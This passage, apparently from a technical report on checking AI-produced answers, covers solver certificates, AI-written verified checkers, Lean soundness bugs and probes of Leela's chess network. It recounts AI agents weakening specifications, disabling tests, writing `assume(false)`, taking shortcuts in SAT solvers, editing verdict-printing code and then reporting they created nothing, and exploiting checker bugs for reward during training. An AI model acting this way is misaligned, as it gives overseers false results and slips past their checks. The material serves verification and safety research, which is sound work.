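The median checking time was about 43 times the solving time. The checker finished 485 of the 695 certificates and exceeded the limit of ten hours or 64 gigabytes of memory on the other 210. The researchers consider this too slow for practical use. One improvement they suggest is adding hints, as LRAT does, so that the checker has fewer steps to work out itself. For SAT, hints have sped up checking so much that it can be faster than solving.

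A certificate may also reveal private information, such as how a company's solver works or details of the system it analysed. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a formula has no solution without showing them the certificate. Unlike a proof of execution, it does not depend on the solver being free of bugs. But the method is still limited to fairly small problems. The existing system ran out of memory on 290 of 510 proofs for problems from a 2002 competition. Karthikeyan and colleagues increased the number that system could certify by about 62%.

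### A system that trusts no solver

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it, and that program can have bugs. Philipp's November 2026 study tests how far this risk can be reduced when AI agents write the checkers. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which define what each program must do, but nobody reviewed the code.

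The threat model assumes that agents may make mistakes or cheat to get a passing result. They might weaken a specification, disable a test, exploit a bug in a checker or report success without evidence. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to satisfy a program verifier by writing `assume(false)`, from which anything follows. Solvers may also return wrong answers, and the software that translates problems for them may introduce errors.

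Each certificate format has two checkers, with one exception noted below. Agents first write a slow checker in Isabelle and prove that it accepts only valid certificates. Other agents then write a fast one in Rust and prove the same with a tool called Verus. An invalid certificate would have to pass both checkers to be accepted. Once a specification has been reviewed, it is frozen, and software blocks the implementing agents from editing it. Every program also comes with a trust manifest, which lists everything that still has to be correct for the program's results to hold. This includes the core of Isabelle, several compilers, the programs that read input files, and the specifications.

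Verus relies on Z3, one of the solvers whose answers the system is meant to check, so Philipp used the system to certify the Z3 answers that Verus had used on 20 pieces of software. It certified all 3,726. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the other 16 involved fixed-length strings of bits, for which there is only one checker. Certifying the answers took about as long as Verus had originally taken. Three of the 20 pieces of software were the fast checkers, but the other 17 were Philipp's own examples, some written to explore what Verus could do, so the perfect score does not predict how the system would perform on other people's code.

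The system also covers answer-set programming, in which the user describes a problem as rules and the solver looks for a set of conclusions that the rules support. Agents modified the solver clingo to produce certificates, which added about 16% to its running time. Both checkers accepted the results of 15,662 of the 15,693 runs that supported certificates.

### Bugs in solvers and in other checkers

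Philipp used these checkers as a reference and found faults in established tools. A checker distributed with drat-trim, a standard program for SAT certificates, accepted an empty clause with no hints. A one-line certificate could therefore presumably "prove" that the correct, three-clause rota has no solution. The drat-trim program itself misread numbers with a leading zero, so that −010 became −8, and accepted a proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable. A third checker, lrat-trim, had a similar fault.

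Five solvers gave wrong "unsat" answers. Z3 did so on a small problem about finite sets, using its default settings. clasp, the search engine inside clingo, reported that a set of rules with two solutions had none, and in another case called a solution optimal when a better one existed. The bug affects only rules in clasp's internal format that clingo would not normally produce.

A new SMT solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. When a script assumed *x* = 1, withdrew that assumption and then assumed *x* = 2, Sundance reported a contradiction and produced a valid certificate for it. Philipp's checker for SAT certificates accepted the certificate because it refuted the problem Sundance had constructed. To catch this error, a checker has to read the original input itself and confirm that the certificate refers to it.

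Philipp reported the main faults on 18 November 2026. Three days later, the clasp developers had fixed both faults reported to them, and the Z3 developers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix. No one had replied to the drat-trim report.

### Testing the safeguards

Philipp also planted defects in the system to see which of them its automatic safeguards would let through.

| Planted defect | Number | Passed at first | Passed after fixes |
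|---|---|---|---|
| False LRAT certificate | 5 | 0 | no fix needed |
| Fault in the translation for the solver | 39 | 0 | no fix needed |
| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to skip a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The failures occurred in the ordinary software around the checkers, not in the parts that had been proved correct. For example, the protection on specification files stopped agents from changing them with editing tools but not with common shell commands. One altered checker correctly rejected a certificate but still printed "VERIFIED", because the proofs did not cover the final printing step.

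The figures after the fixes show only that the system now stops these particular defects. The safeguards run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could still get around them. All the agents also came from one family of models and may share blind spots. Philipp first planned to use AI agents as attackers. One of them changed the code that prints the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing, but after that the agents' safety training made them refuse or stop.

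In an earlier episode, agents wrote a program to check that Verus had translated its queries for Z3 correctly. The program reported complete success every time, but four of six independent reviews by other agents found errors in its specification. In one case, two programs read the same specially constructed name differently, and the system certified a false result.

### Solvers written by AI agents

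If a sound checker accepts a solver's certificate, the answer is equally trustworthy whether an expert or a language model wrote the solver. Two projects in which agents wrote solvers show how much this depends on the checker being sound and accepting the certificate.

*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system that began with five strong SAT solvers from 2024. Agents modified the code over 70 rounds, keeping changes that improved performance. The best resulting solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 SAT competition, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same machines.

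Each new version first had to compile and handle 115 simple formulas, and then ran on problems with known answers. The researchers checked every solution against its formula and every "unsat" answer with an external DRAT checker. Four versions gave wrong results or invalid proofs, and 11 others crashed on some problems. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems.

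The agents also had written rules that forbade guessing and required certificates. In an early trial without those rules, seven of 20 rounds failed. Agents tried shortcuts, such as stopping early and predicting that a formula had a solution, or weakened the code that produced proofs. The certificate checks exposed many of these attempts. An agent rewarded for speed might also find a flaw in the checker, like those in drat-trim.

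The agent in *LLM2SMT* built an SMT solver from scratch for problems about equality. The solver solved 7,468 benchmark problems, close to Z3's 7,500. The researchers found several bugs by comparing its answers on random formulas with those of an established solver. They also used an established solver to confirm the solutions the new solver found.

They had much less success with certificates. The agent's solver wrote its "unsat" proofs for Lean, and Lean accepted only 285 of about 4,170. In 2,244 cases, one of Lean's automatic proof tools could not fill in a step. Most of the other failed proofs exceeded time or memory limits. The agent had trouble judging which steps it needed to spell out for the tool. For one type of problem, the researchers had to write an example proof themselves.

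They found no false proofs, so the failures do not suggest that the answers were wrong. But for about 93% of these "unsat" results, a user would have to rely on the testing, and therefore on the quality of the agent's code. If the same solver reported that no rota existed and the checker rejected its certificate, the language model should tell the manager that the question is still open.

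## Proof assistants and the software that accepts a proof

A checker for SAT certificates reads a list of clauses in a fixed format, whereas a Lean proof begins as a program that can define its own notation, start searches and run arbitrary code while Lean processes it. Mathematicians like this flexibility, but it also creates more ways for a faulty or deliberately deceptive proof to pass.

### From tactics to a verdict

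Suppose a language model has to prove that Ann must work, given that Ann or Ben works and that Ben works only if Ann does. This is the same inference as step 5 of the SAT certificate. In Lean, the model could write:

```
theorem ann_works (x y : Prop) (h₁ : x ∨ y) (h₂ : y → x) : x := by
  cases h₁ with
  | inl a => exact a
  | inr b => exact h₂ b
```

The first line is the formal statement. The others are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The tactic `cases` splits the problem in two. In the first case Ann works, so nothing remains to prove. In the second case Ben works, and the second rule then requires Ann to work.

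Lean next elaborates the file, which means that it works out what each symbol refers to, fills in details the author left out and runs the tactics. The result is a proof term, an expression in Lean's small core language. Here it amounts to

`Or.elim h₁ (fun a => a) (fun b => h₂ b)`.

In the core language, every expression has a type. A claim is a type, and a proof of the claim is an expression of that type. `Or.elim` takes three arguments: a proof of "*x* or *y*", a way to get from *x* to the goal, and a way to get from *y* to the goal. The kernel confirms that the term supplies all three, so the whole expression is a proof of the goal.

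The model could have replaced the last three lines with `tauto`, a tactic that searches for a logical argument automatically. The kernel would check the resulting term in the same way. A bug in `tauto` might therefore stop it from finding a proof, but the kernel should still reject any invalid term that `tauto` produced.

| Stage | Result | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a file | Statement and tactics | The meaning of the statement and of the definitions it uses |
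| Lean elaborates the file | Formal statement and proof term | Lean's reading of the statement, including any notation that the file changes |
| The kernel checks the term | Accepted or rejected | Lean's logic, the axioms, the kernel's code, and the software and hardware it runs on |
| Other software reports the result | "Proved" | The link between this theorem and the kernel's verdict |

The last column omits the tactics because the kernel checks what they produce, but the software the kernel runs on belongs there. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describe two faults in such software, which Lean's developers fixed in August. Older versions of an arithmetic library could give wrong results in rare cases. On machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, an overflowing counter could also corrupt the kernel's data and cause it to accept a false proof.

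### A proof of 13 million lines

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They worked through a platform called Prove2Me, which members of DAPLab, a Columbia University group, helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform tracks which theorems depend on which, so many agents can work on different branches at once. The run began on 7 August, Fermat's theorem was added to the tree as an open goal later that day, and the agents proved it on 17 August.

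According to Anthropic's technical report, the result contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish.

Nobody has to read the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to know whether the theorem is true. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A reader can check in a few minutes that the Lean statement matches this, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, says the proof makes "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

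If the agents had defined some advanced object wrongly along the way, the theorems about it would concern the wrong object. But any argument that reached Fermat's statement would still have to be valid, because the statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. People need to read more to check a theorem about fluid flow, because its statement depends on the definitions of a fluid, a solution and a smooth force.

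A reader who wants to know why the theorem is true gets less help. The tree shows which results depend on which, but most of the code is machine-written, and Anthropic says it is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The finished proof also omits the approaches the agents tried and abandoned.

### A prover that records every decision

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a small prover that works on a narrow range of problems and saves every decision it makes.

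Its language model has 135 million parameters and never writes Lean. At each step, the model chooses one of 194 operations and the numbers to use with it. A conventional program then carries out the operation in exact arithmetic and returns a certificate that the step was correct, along with the new state of the problem, which the model uses to choose the next operation. When the sequence of operations is complete, another conventional program turns it into a Lean proof by filling in templates.

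One test problem was to prove that

*v*² + 2*u*² + 2*w*² + *z*² − 2*yv* + *y*² + 2*x*² + 4*v* − 12*u* − 4*w* − 4*z* − 4*y* − 8*x* + 57 ≥ −7.

The system moves everything to the left and removes one square at a time. If *R* is what remains before a step, the step leaves

*R*′ = *R* − *mℓ*²,

where *m* is a positive whole number and *ℓ* is a simple expression such as *w* − 1. In five steps, the system removed (*y* − *v* − 2)², 2(*w* − 1)², 2(*u* − 3)², (*z* − 2)² and 2(*x* − 2)², which left 28. A sixth step finished the proof, since squares cannot be negative and neither can 28. Anyone can confirm the decomposition by multiplying out the brackets.

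Zhou and Li chose this division of labour because a long proof fails if any essential number in it is wrong. If a model gets each number right 90% of the time, a proof with 15 such numbers has a 21% chance of being correct. When the same small model wrote full proofs itself, Lean accepted none of its answers to the 218 test problems, compared with 191 under the final design.

The saved decisions helped the researchers improve an earlier version that had failed on 101 problems. The records showed that the first error always came in the last step. The model had been choosing that step from a state one step out of date, and giving it the current state reduced the failures to 27. The records also included the probability the model had assigned to each choice. In 55 of the 101 errors, it had given the wrong choice a probability of at least 90%, so a monitor that watched for low confidence would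 have missed most of them.

The design also makes Lean's acceptance of a proof more reliable, because the model can only choose from a list and so cannot add an axiom, redefine a symbol or write code that interferes with Lean.

The tradeoff is a narrow range of problems. The 218 test problems came from three families that the researchers generated to guarantee a solution existed. On Lean-Workbook, a public collection, a version with 220 operations proved 60% of the 3,536 problems that the researchers could grade. The record is short partly because the model always takes its first choice and never goes back, so it makes only about six decisions per problem. Like the record of the board-game search, it lists the system's choices but not the reasons for them.

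### Accepted without a full check

The large Fermat proof and the small proofs from SCOPE both depend on the software that accepts them. Several of that software's failures were unrelated to the kernel's logic.

One bug involved `apply?`, a Lean tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. Lean marks an unfinished proof with a placeholder called `sorry` and normally prints a warning about it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that in versions before 4.20.0, a certain kind of type mismatch could suppress the warning after `apply?`. Lean then reported success although the theorem had not gone through the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. One was for a miniF2F problem, and two were for problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems.

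The proofs looked fairly ordinary. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, pointed out that people had expected such a failure only if someone wrote special code to cause it, but an everyday tactic had caused this one. Rute worried that a bug in a more powerful tactic would be much harder to notice, because a very short proof might simply mean that the tactic was effective.

Lean accepts added axioms without proof. These can be legitimate, but a prover that declares the theorem itself as an axiom has proved nothing. Lean also treats `sorry` internally as an axiom, one that can be used to prove any claim.

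Compiled evaluation also adds to the software that must be trusted. Some proofs require long calculations, which the kernel carries out slowly. A Lean tactic called `native_decide` runs the calculation as compiled code instead, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. A proof that uses this tactic therefore depends on the correctness of Lean's compiler and of every hand-written replacement for a library function.

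In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found a case where that trust was misplaced. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a low-level text function that gave one result under its logical definition and another when compiled. The results differed only for extreme inputs, but that was enough to prove a contradiction, which the company used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's kernel worked as designed, and the editor displayed the blue check marks that indicate an accepted proof.

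A file can also change the meaning of its own statement. Rute gave the example of a file that redefines the plus sign and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts this as a theorem about the new operation, but Lean displays it with an ordinary plus sign. This differs from a wrong translation of the problem because the displayed statement may match the request exactly.

### Bugs in the kernel

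Kernels contain bugs as well. In early 2026, people working with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counted nine open and 74 closed reports of ways to prove a contradiction in Agda, a third proof assistant.

Lean had several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, its developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only while running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get false theorems accepted in cruder ways.

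Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted proof that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's developers, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The first was in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types that contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. To process these, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type. This step dropped some unused parameters, and the kernel never checked their contents. Nanoda did check them, but an older version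 failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The proof put an expression that exploited Nanoda's bug inside the parameters that Lean's kernel did not check.

Bailey's project had fixed the nanoda bug about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested instead that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

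The deception lasted only until 28 July, when Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. Kumar seems to have meant the proof as a provocation. The September 2026 essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* says Kumar released it to draw attention to a company that uses a different, formally verified checker.

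More bugs followed in August. In one, Lean's kernel stored earlier comparisons in a way that made the result of a new one depend on their order. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported it using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent used it to build two different false proofs. Nanoda rejected both. In another, Lean's kernel could treat a malformed expression as harmless data and skip a safeguard. OpenAI's models also used this bug to produce a false proof, which nanoda accepted.

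### What each defence would have caught

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks, each stricter than the last. The blue check marks are enough for an honest author working with trusted libraries, but they do not reveal a `sorry` in an earlier theorem that the current one uses. To find one, a reader can have Lean list every axiom the proof depends on, normally at most three standard ones.

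That list would have exposed the Trail of Bits proof, which depended on a fourth axiom added by `native_decide`. Accepting only the three standard names is safer than searching for known bad ones. Lean's documentation gives one name for the axiom behind compiled evaluation, but the axiom in the Trail of Bits example has a different name, so a filter for the documented name would have missed it.

The next tool, lean4checker, reruns the kernel on the proofs that Lean saved while processing a file. This catches code that added a theorem to Lean's records without having the kernel check it. It would not have been enough to catch the `apply?` bug because, as Rute notes, it does not check that the expected theorem exists.

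The strictest option is comparator. A trusted person writes the formal statement in a separate file, together with a list of permitted axioms. Comparator processes the untrusted proof in a sandbox, which limits what any code in the proof can do to the rest of the computer. It exports the proof as plain data and checks it in a separate process outside the sandbox. Finally, it confirms that the theorem matches the trusted statement and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.

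| Failure | Would have caught it | Would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem missing after `apply?` | Comparator | lean4checker alone |
| `sorry` in an earlier theorem, or an added axiom | Axiom listing | Blue check marks |
| Compiled code that disagrees with the logic | Axiom listing | Blue check marks |
| Redefined plus sign | Comparator | Axiom listing, lean4checker |
| Kernel bug fixed on 22 July | Checking in a separate process | The kernel in the original process |
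| False disproof of Collatz | Current version of nanoda | Comparator with Lean's kernel only, older nanoda |
| Order-dependent comparisons | Nanoda | Lean's kernel |
| Malformed expression treated as data | Probably lean4lean | Nanoda |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues disagree with the first row, writing that comparator does not address the `apply?` bug. But comparator has to find the named theorem in the exported data before it can compare the statement, and a theorem that never reached Lean's records should not be there. Rute proposed a tool of this kind partly because of the DeepSeek case.

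The last three rows show the value and limits of a second kernel. The release notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list five definite soundness bugs, including the one behind the Collatz proof. Comparator protected its users from three of them. The other two could still be exploited after the export and would have misled anyone who relied on Lean's kernel alone.

A second kernel helps most when it is not copied from the first. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types followed the original kernel's. Lean's developers believe Lean4lean did not have the August bug that nanoda shared. The kernel's version also matters, and the release notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda along with Lean.

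The developers have also added checks inside the kernel. Since August, for example, it has verified some of the rules it generates for inductive types. Before then, it used those rules without checking them. Breitner's new tool, lean-inductive-models, translates these types into simpler ones that are easier to check, and it caught both false proofs built from order-dependent comparisons.

Even with every check in place, someone has to read the trusted statement, and the sandbox and comparator's own code have to work. The developers acknowledge in comparator's README, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, that nobody had independently tested the tool against malicious inputs.

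### Whether fast repairs are enough

These episodes can be read as evidence that the design works. A small kernel gives experts a limited amount of code to examine, and a fix there protects every proof. The developers repaired the Collatz bug within an hour of the report. They merged a fix for part of the Trail of Bits fault in about three hours and for the rest in five days. The Collatz bug was also an error in the program that implements the logic, not in the logic itself. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz proof, notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

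The other reading is that training now rewards models for finding these bugs. In reinforcement learning, a prover tries many proofs and receives a reward when the checker accepts one. If a false proof passes because of a bug, it earns the same reward as a real one, and training makes similar proofs more likely, even if the model has no intention to deceive. GasStationManager, a participant in Rute's discussion, concluded that with enough exploration a model is likely to find any flaw in the checker.

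Faulty training problems make this worse. When a formal statement is false, like some that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found, a model can earn the reward only by exploiting the checker. A developer could also look for bugs by deliberately including statements known to be false, since any accepted proof of one would reveal a bug.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between its two authors, who sign as Max and Thomas, on how serious the problem will become. Max expects that within a year, someone will publish an AI-written proof that passes comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers and takes them 48 hours or more to recognise as flawed. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max also points out that outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean bugs in deliberate searches or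 found some while cheating during training.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects models to find more bugs and to cheat, but doubts they could hide it for long. A false proof that passes comparator has to exist as exported data, which experts can load safely and examine in many ways. Most tricks also fail under a slightly different test. For example, Lean rejects the malformed type from the Collatz proof before the kernel runs if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. Thomas is more worried about small exploits inside very large proofs, since models can now produce millions of lines.

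Thomas's argument is stronger for famous theorems. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts at once, and Max says anyone who reviewed Kumar's could find the trick. But how quickly a reported bug is fixed is little guide to how long a bug can go unnoticed in a proof that nobody has reason to doubt. A company might use Lean to check thousands of small claims about its software each day, and no expert would look at most of them.

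Proofs get even less human attention during training, and developers have reason to choose weaker checks because they are faster. Bailey wrote in 2025 that replaying a whole project is too slow for a training loop. The company Axiom offers a proof-checking service. Its documentation, Axiom's *verify_proof*, says that the service trusts the Lean environment so that it can handle large volumes, and that a creative adversary could exploit this. For untrusted code, Axiom recommends slower tools that run proofs in isolation. The Lean Language Reference likewise recommends comparator mainly for high-risk uses such as prize competitions, although its definition of malicious code includes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

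A developer could compromise by using a fast check for most training proofs and running comparator with two current kernels on a random sample, plus any proof that is unusually short for its problem. If the sample contained a false proof, the developer could recheck everything saved so far. Claude's agents finished the Fermat proof four days before Lean 4.33.1 came out, but anyone can recheck it with a later kernel without repeating the 11-day search. A model that has already learned from false proofs is harder to repair, because fixing the checker does not undo the training.

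## Looking inside networks that have learned to search

Lean's kernel can reject a bad proof without any information about how the prover found it. A chess program's answer is harder to check, because it is usually just a move and a score. If a language model queries such a program and passes the move on, nobody can quickly confirm that the move is the best one. An overseer can still examine the program's past results, a log of its search, or the network that guides the search.

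### How the search chooses a move

Many programs that combine search with a trained network follow the design of AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, called the move's prior, and a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result. A search program uses these numbers to build a tree of possible continuations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the version of the rule that Leela uses. For each move *a* from a position *s*, the program stores the prior *P*, the number of visits *N*, and the average value *Q* of the positions it has evaluated after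 that move. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

score(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √(total visits to all moves from *s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

The *Q* term favours moves that have led to good positions. The other term favours moves with a high prior and few visits, and *c* sets how much weight it gets.

Here is an invented position after nine simulations, with *c* = 1:

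| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rook move | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.36 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.3 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.50 |
| Pawn move | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 + 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.15 |

The next simulation follows the knight sacrifice and keeps applying the rule until it reaches a position the network has not evaluated. Suppose the network gives that position a value of 0.50 for the player who sacrificed. The average for the sacrifice rises to (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.50)/3 = 0.30 and its score to 0.54, so the simulation after that follows it again. If the value had been −0.40, the average would have fallen to 0 and the score to 0.24, and the search would have gone back to the rook move, which now scores 0.37.

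The program updates every move along the path in this way, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. When the search ends, it plays the move with the most visits. During training, the program adjusts the network to bring its priors closer to each move's share of the visits and its values closer to the results of the games.

### What a log of the tree contains

An engineer can save the whole search tree. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, few enough for a patient chess player to replay the main lines. In matches it examined about 80,000 positions per second, or nearly five million in a one-minute search. A person would need software to summarise that many, but could still read any single logged position.

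The log also contains the priors and values, but not the reasons for them. Older chess programs' evaluations were easier to follow. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that people had chosen, such as material and king safety, so an engineer could see which features had changed the score. Leela instead evaluates positions with a network of about 100 million parameters.

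Silver and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's search reduces the damage from bad evaluations. Conventional chess programs assume best play by both sides, which can carry the largest error in the tree up to the final decision. AlphaZero averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel. This works well if the errors vary between positions, but averaging cannot remove an error that the network makes in every position it examines.

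### Strong play without a certificate

Some chess moves do have a short certificate. If White can force checkmate in two moves, the certificate consists of White's first move and a mating answer to each legal reply. But if Black has 30 legal replies at every turn, the certificate for a forced mate in ten would have to cover up to 30⁹ sequences of replies, or about 20 trillion, although many of these would lead to the same positions.

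Most recommended moves do not force mate. To prove that such a move is best, a program would have to establish its result against every defence and show that no other move does better. In the planning example, one short sentence covered every situation the porter could reach, but nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for ordinary chess positions. Exhaustive tables of perfect play exist, but when Silver and colleagues wrote, the tables covered only positions with at most six or seven pieces, and a game starts with 32.

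People therefore trust these programs mainly because they win. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish in 2017. But results against normal opponents may be a poor guide to how a program plays in unusual positions, as researchers found with KataGo, a superhuman Go program.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that researchers trained specifically to beat KataGo. It was not good at Go in general. It won by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then capturing the ring, which KataGo failed to protect. The attack worked even when KataGo's search used up to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

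KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 visits per move. The developer added more attack positions in February 2024, but another retrained attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had succeeded more often against an undefended KataGo, so the training seems to have helped, but not enough to make the program reliable. Another attacker used a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones.

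Extra search did not solve the problem, probably because the same network evaluates every position in the tree. If it misjudges rings in general, evaluating a million more positions with the same ring will repeat the mistake. To find such a blind spot before an opponent does, an overseer would have to test the network against hostile opponents or study how it works inside.

### Probes, patching and steering

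A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's latent states, such as the square where a piece will land two moves later. If the probe succeeds, the latent states probably contain that information, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned to work out the answer itself. To test for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and compare the results.

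Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two positions that differ in a small detail, copy part of the latent state from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. A simpler method, ablation, sets part of the network to zero.

Researchers steer a network by pushing its latent state in a chosen direction or strengthening particular weights, then check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. A successful prediction supports their explanation of the network, although the intervention can have the expected effect for other reasons.

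### Look-ahead inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that supplies the priors for Leela's tree search, with the search switched off. The network plays well alone, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The paper tests whether it has learned to look ahead internally or only to recognise promising patterns on the current board.

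In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. Leela's network has a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each token. If the network looks ahead, it might therefore store information about the rook's future move in the vector for h4.

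The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. For each, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. The change was therefore more likely to involve something that only deeper analysis would reveal. They then patched one square at a time.

In one of the later layers, patching the destination of the player's second move, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which is equivalent to lowering its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

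They also found a component that often carried information from the second move's destination back to the first's, where the network needs it to choose a move. A single number controls how much information this component passes between any two squares. Setting the number for these two destinations to zero, one of about 1.5 million similar numbers, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other components matched the way particular pieces move. When the researchers used these to block information about what the player's piece could do after its second move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

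Finally, a probe given the destination of the first move identified the destination of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a random network. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them.

But the evidence covers a narrow set of positions. All the puzzles were hard ones that Leela had solved. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues also did not work out the full algorithm or test whether the network compares different lines of play.

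In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined whether Leela's network considers alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which it was almost equally likely to choose either of two good moves. Disrupting the player's second move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it weighs both lines.

Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves. Patching the third had a clear effect in many types of puzzle. Probes for the fourth had low accuracy, though still better than on a random network, and the fourth move seems to be close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The component that carried information backwards mattered a lot when the opponent captured on the first move's square, but much less in other puzzles. No single component stood out when all three moves landed on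 different squares. Cruz concludes that the results cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Correct moves that never reach the output

Even if a network looks ahead correctly, it may play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues took the part of Leela's network that chooses a move and applied it to the latent states after each layer, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final layer did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

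The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these cases. The backward link that Jenner and colleagues found still affected the probability of the correct move, and probes could identify the player's second move in up to 79% of the unsolved puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. In 97% of the unsolved puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

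The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers generally favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong here. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

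With steering, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved at first, so steering did more than restore moves the network had already found. Another test supports the safety explanation more directly. When the researchers steered an early layer to favour attacks on the opponent's king, about three quarters of the improvement in the recovered puzzles still arose in the final layer.

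Tree search usually corrected the error. This table gives the share of the 8,648 puzzles in which Leela played the correct first move with different search limits:

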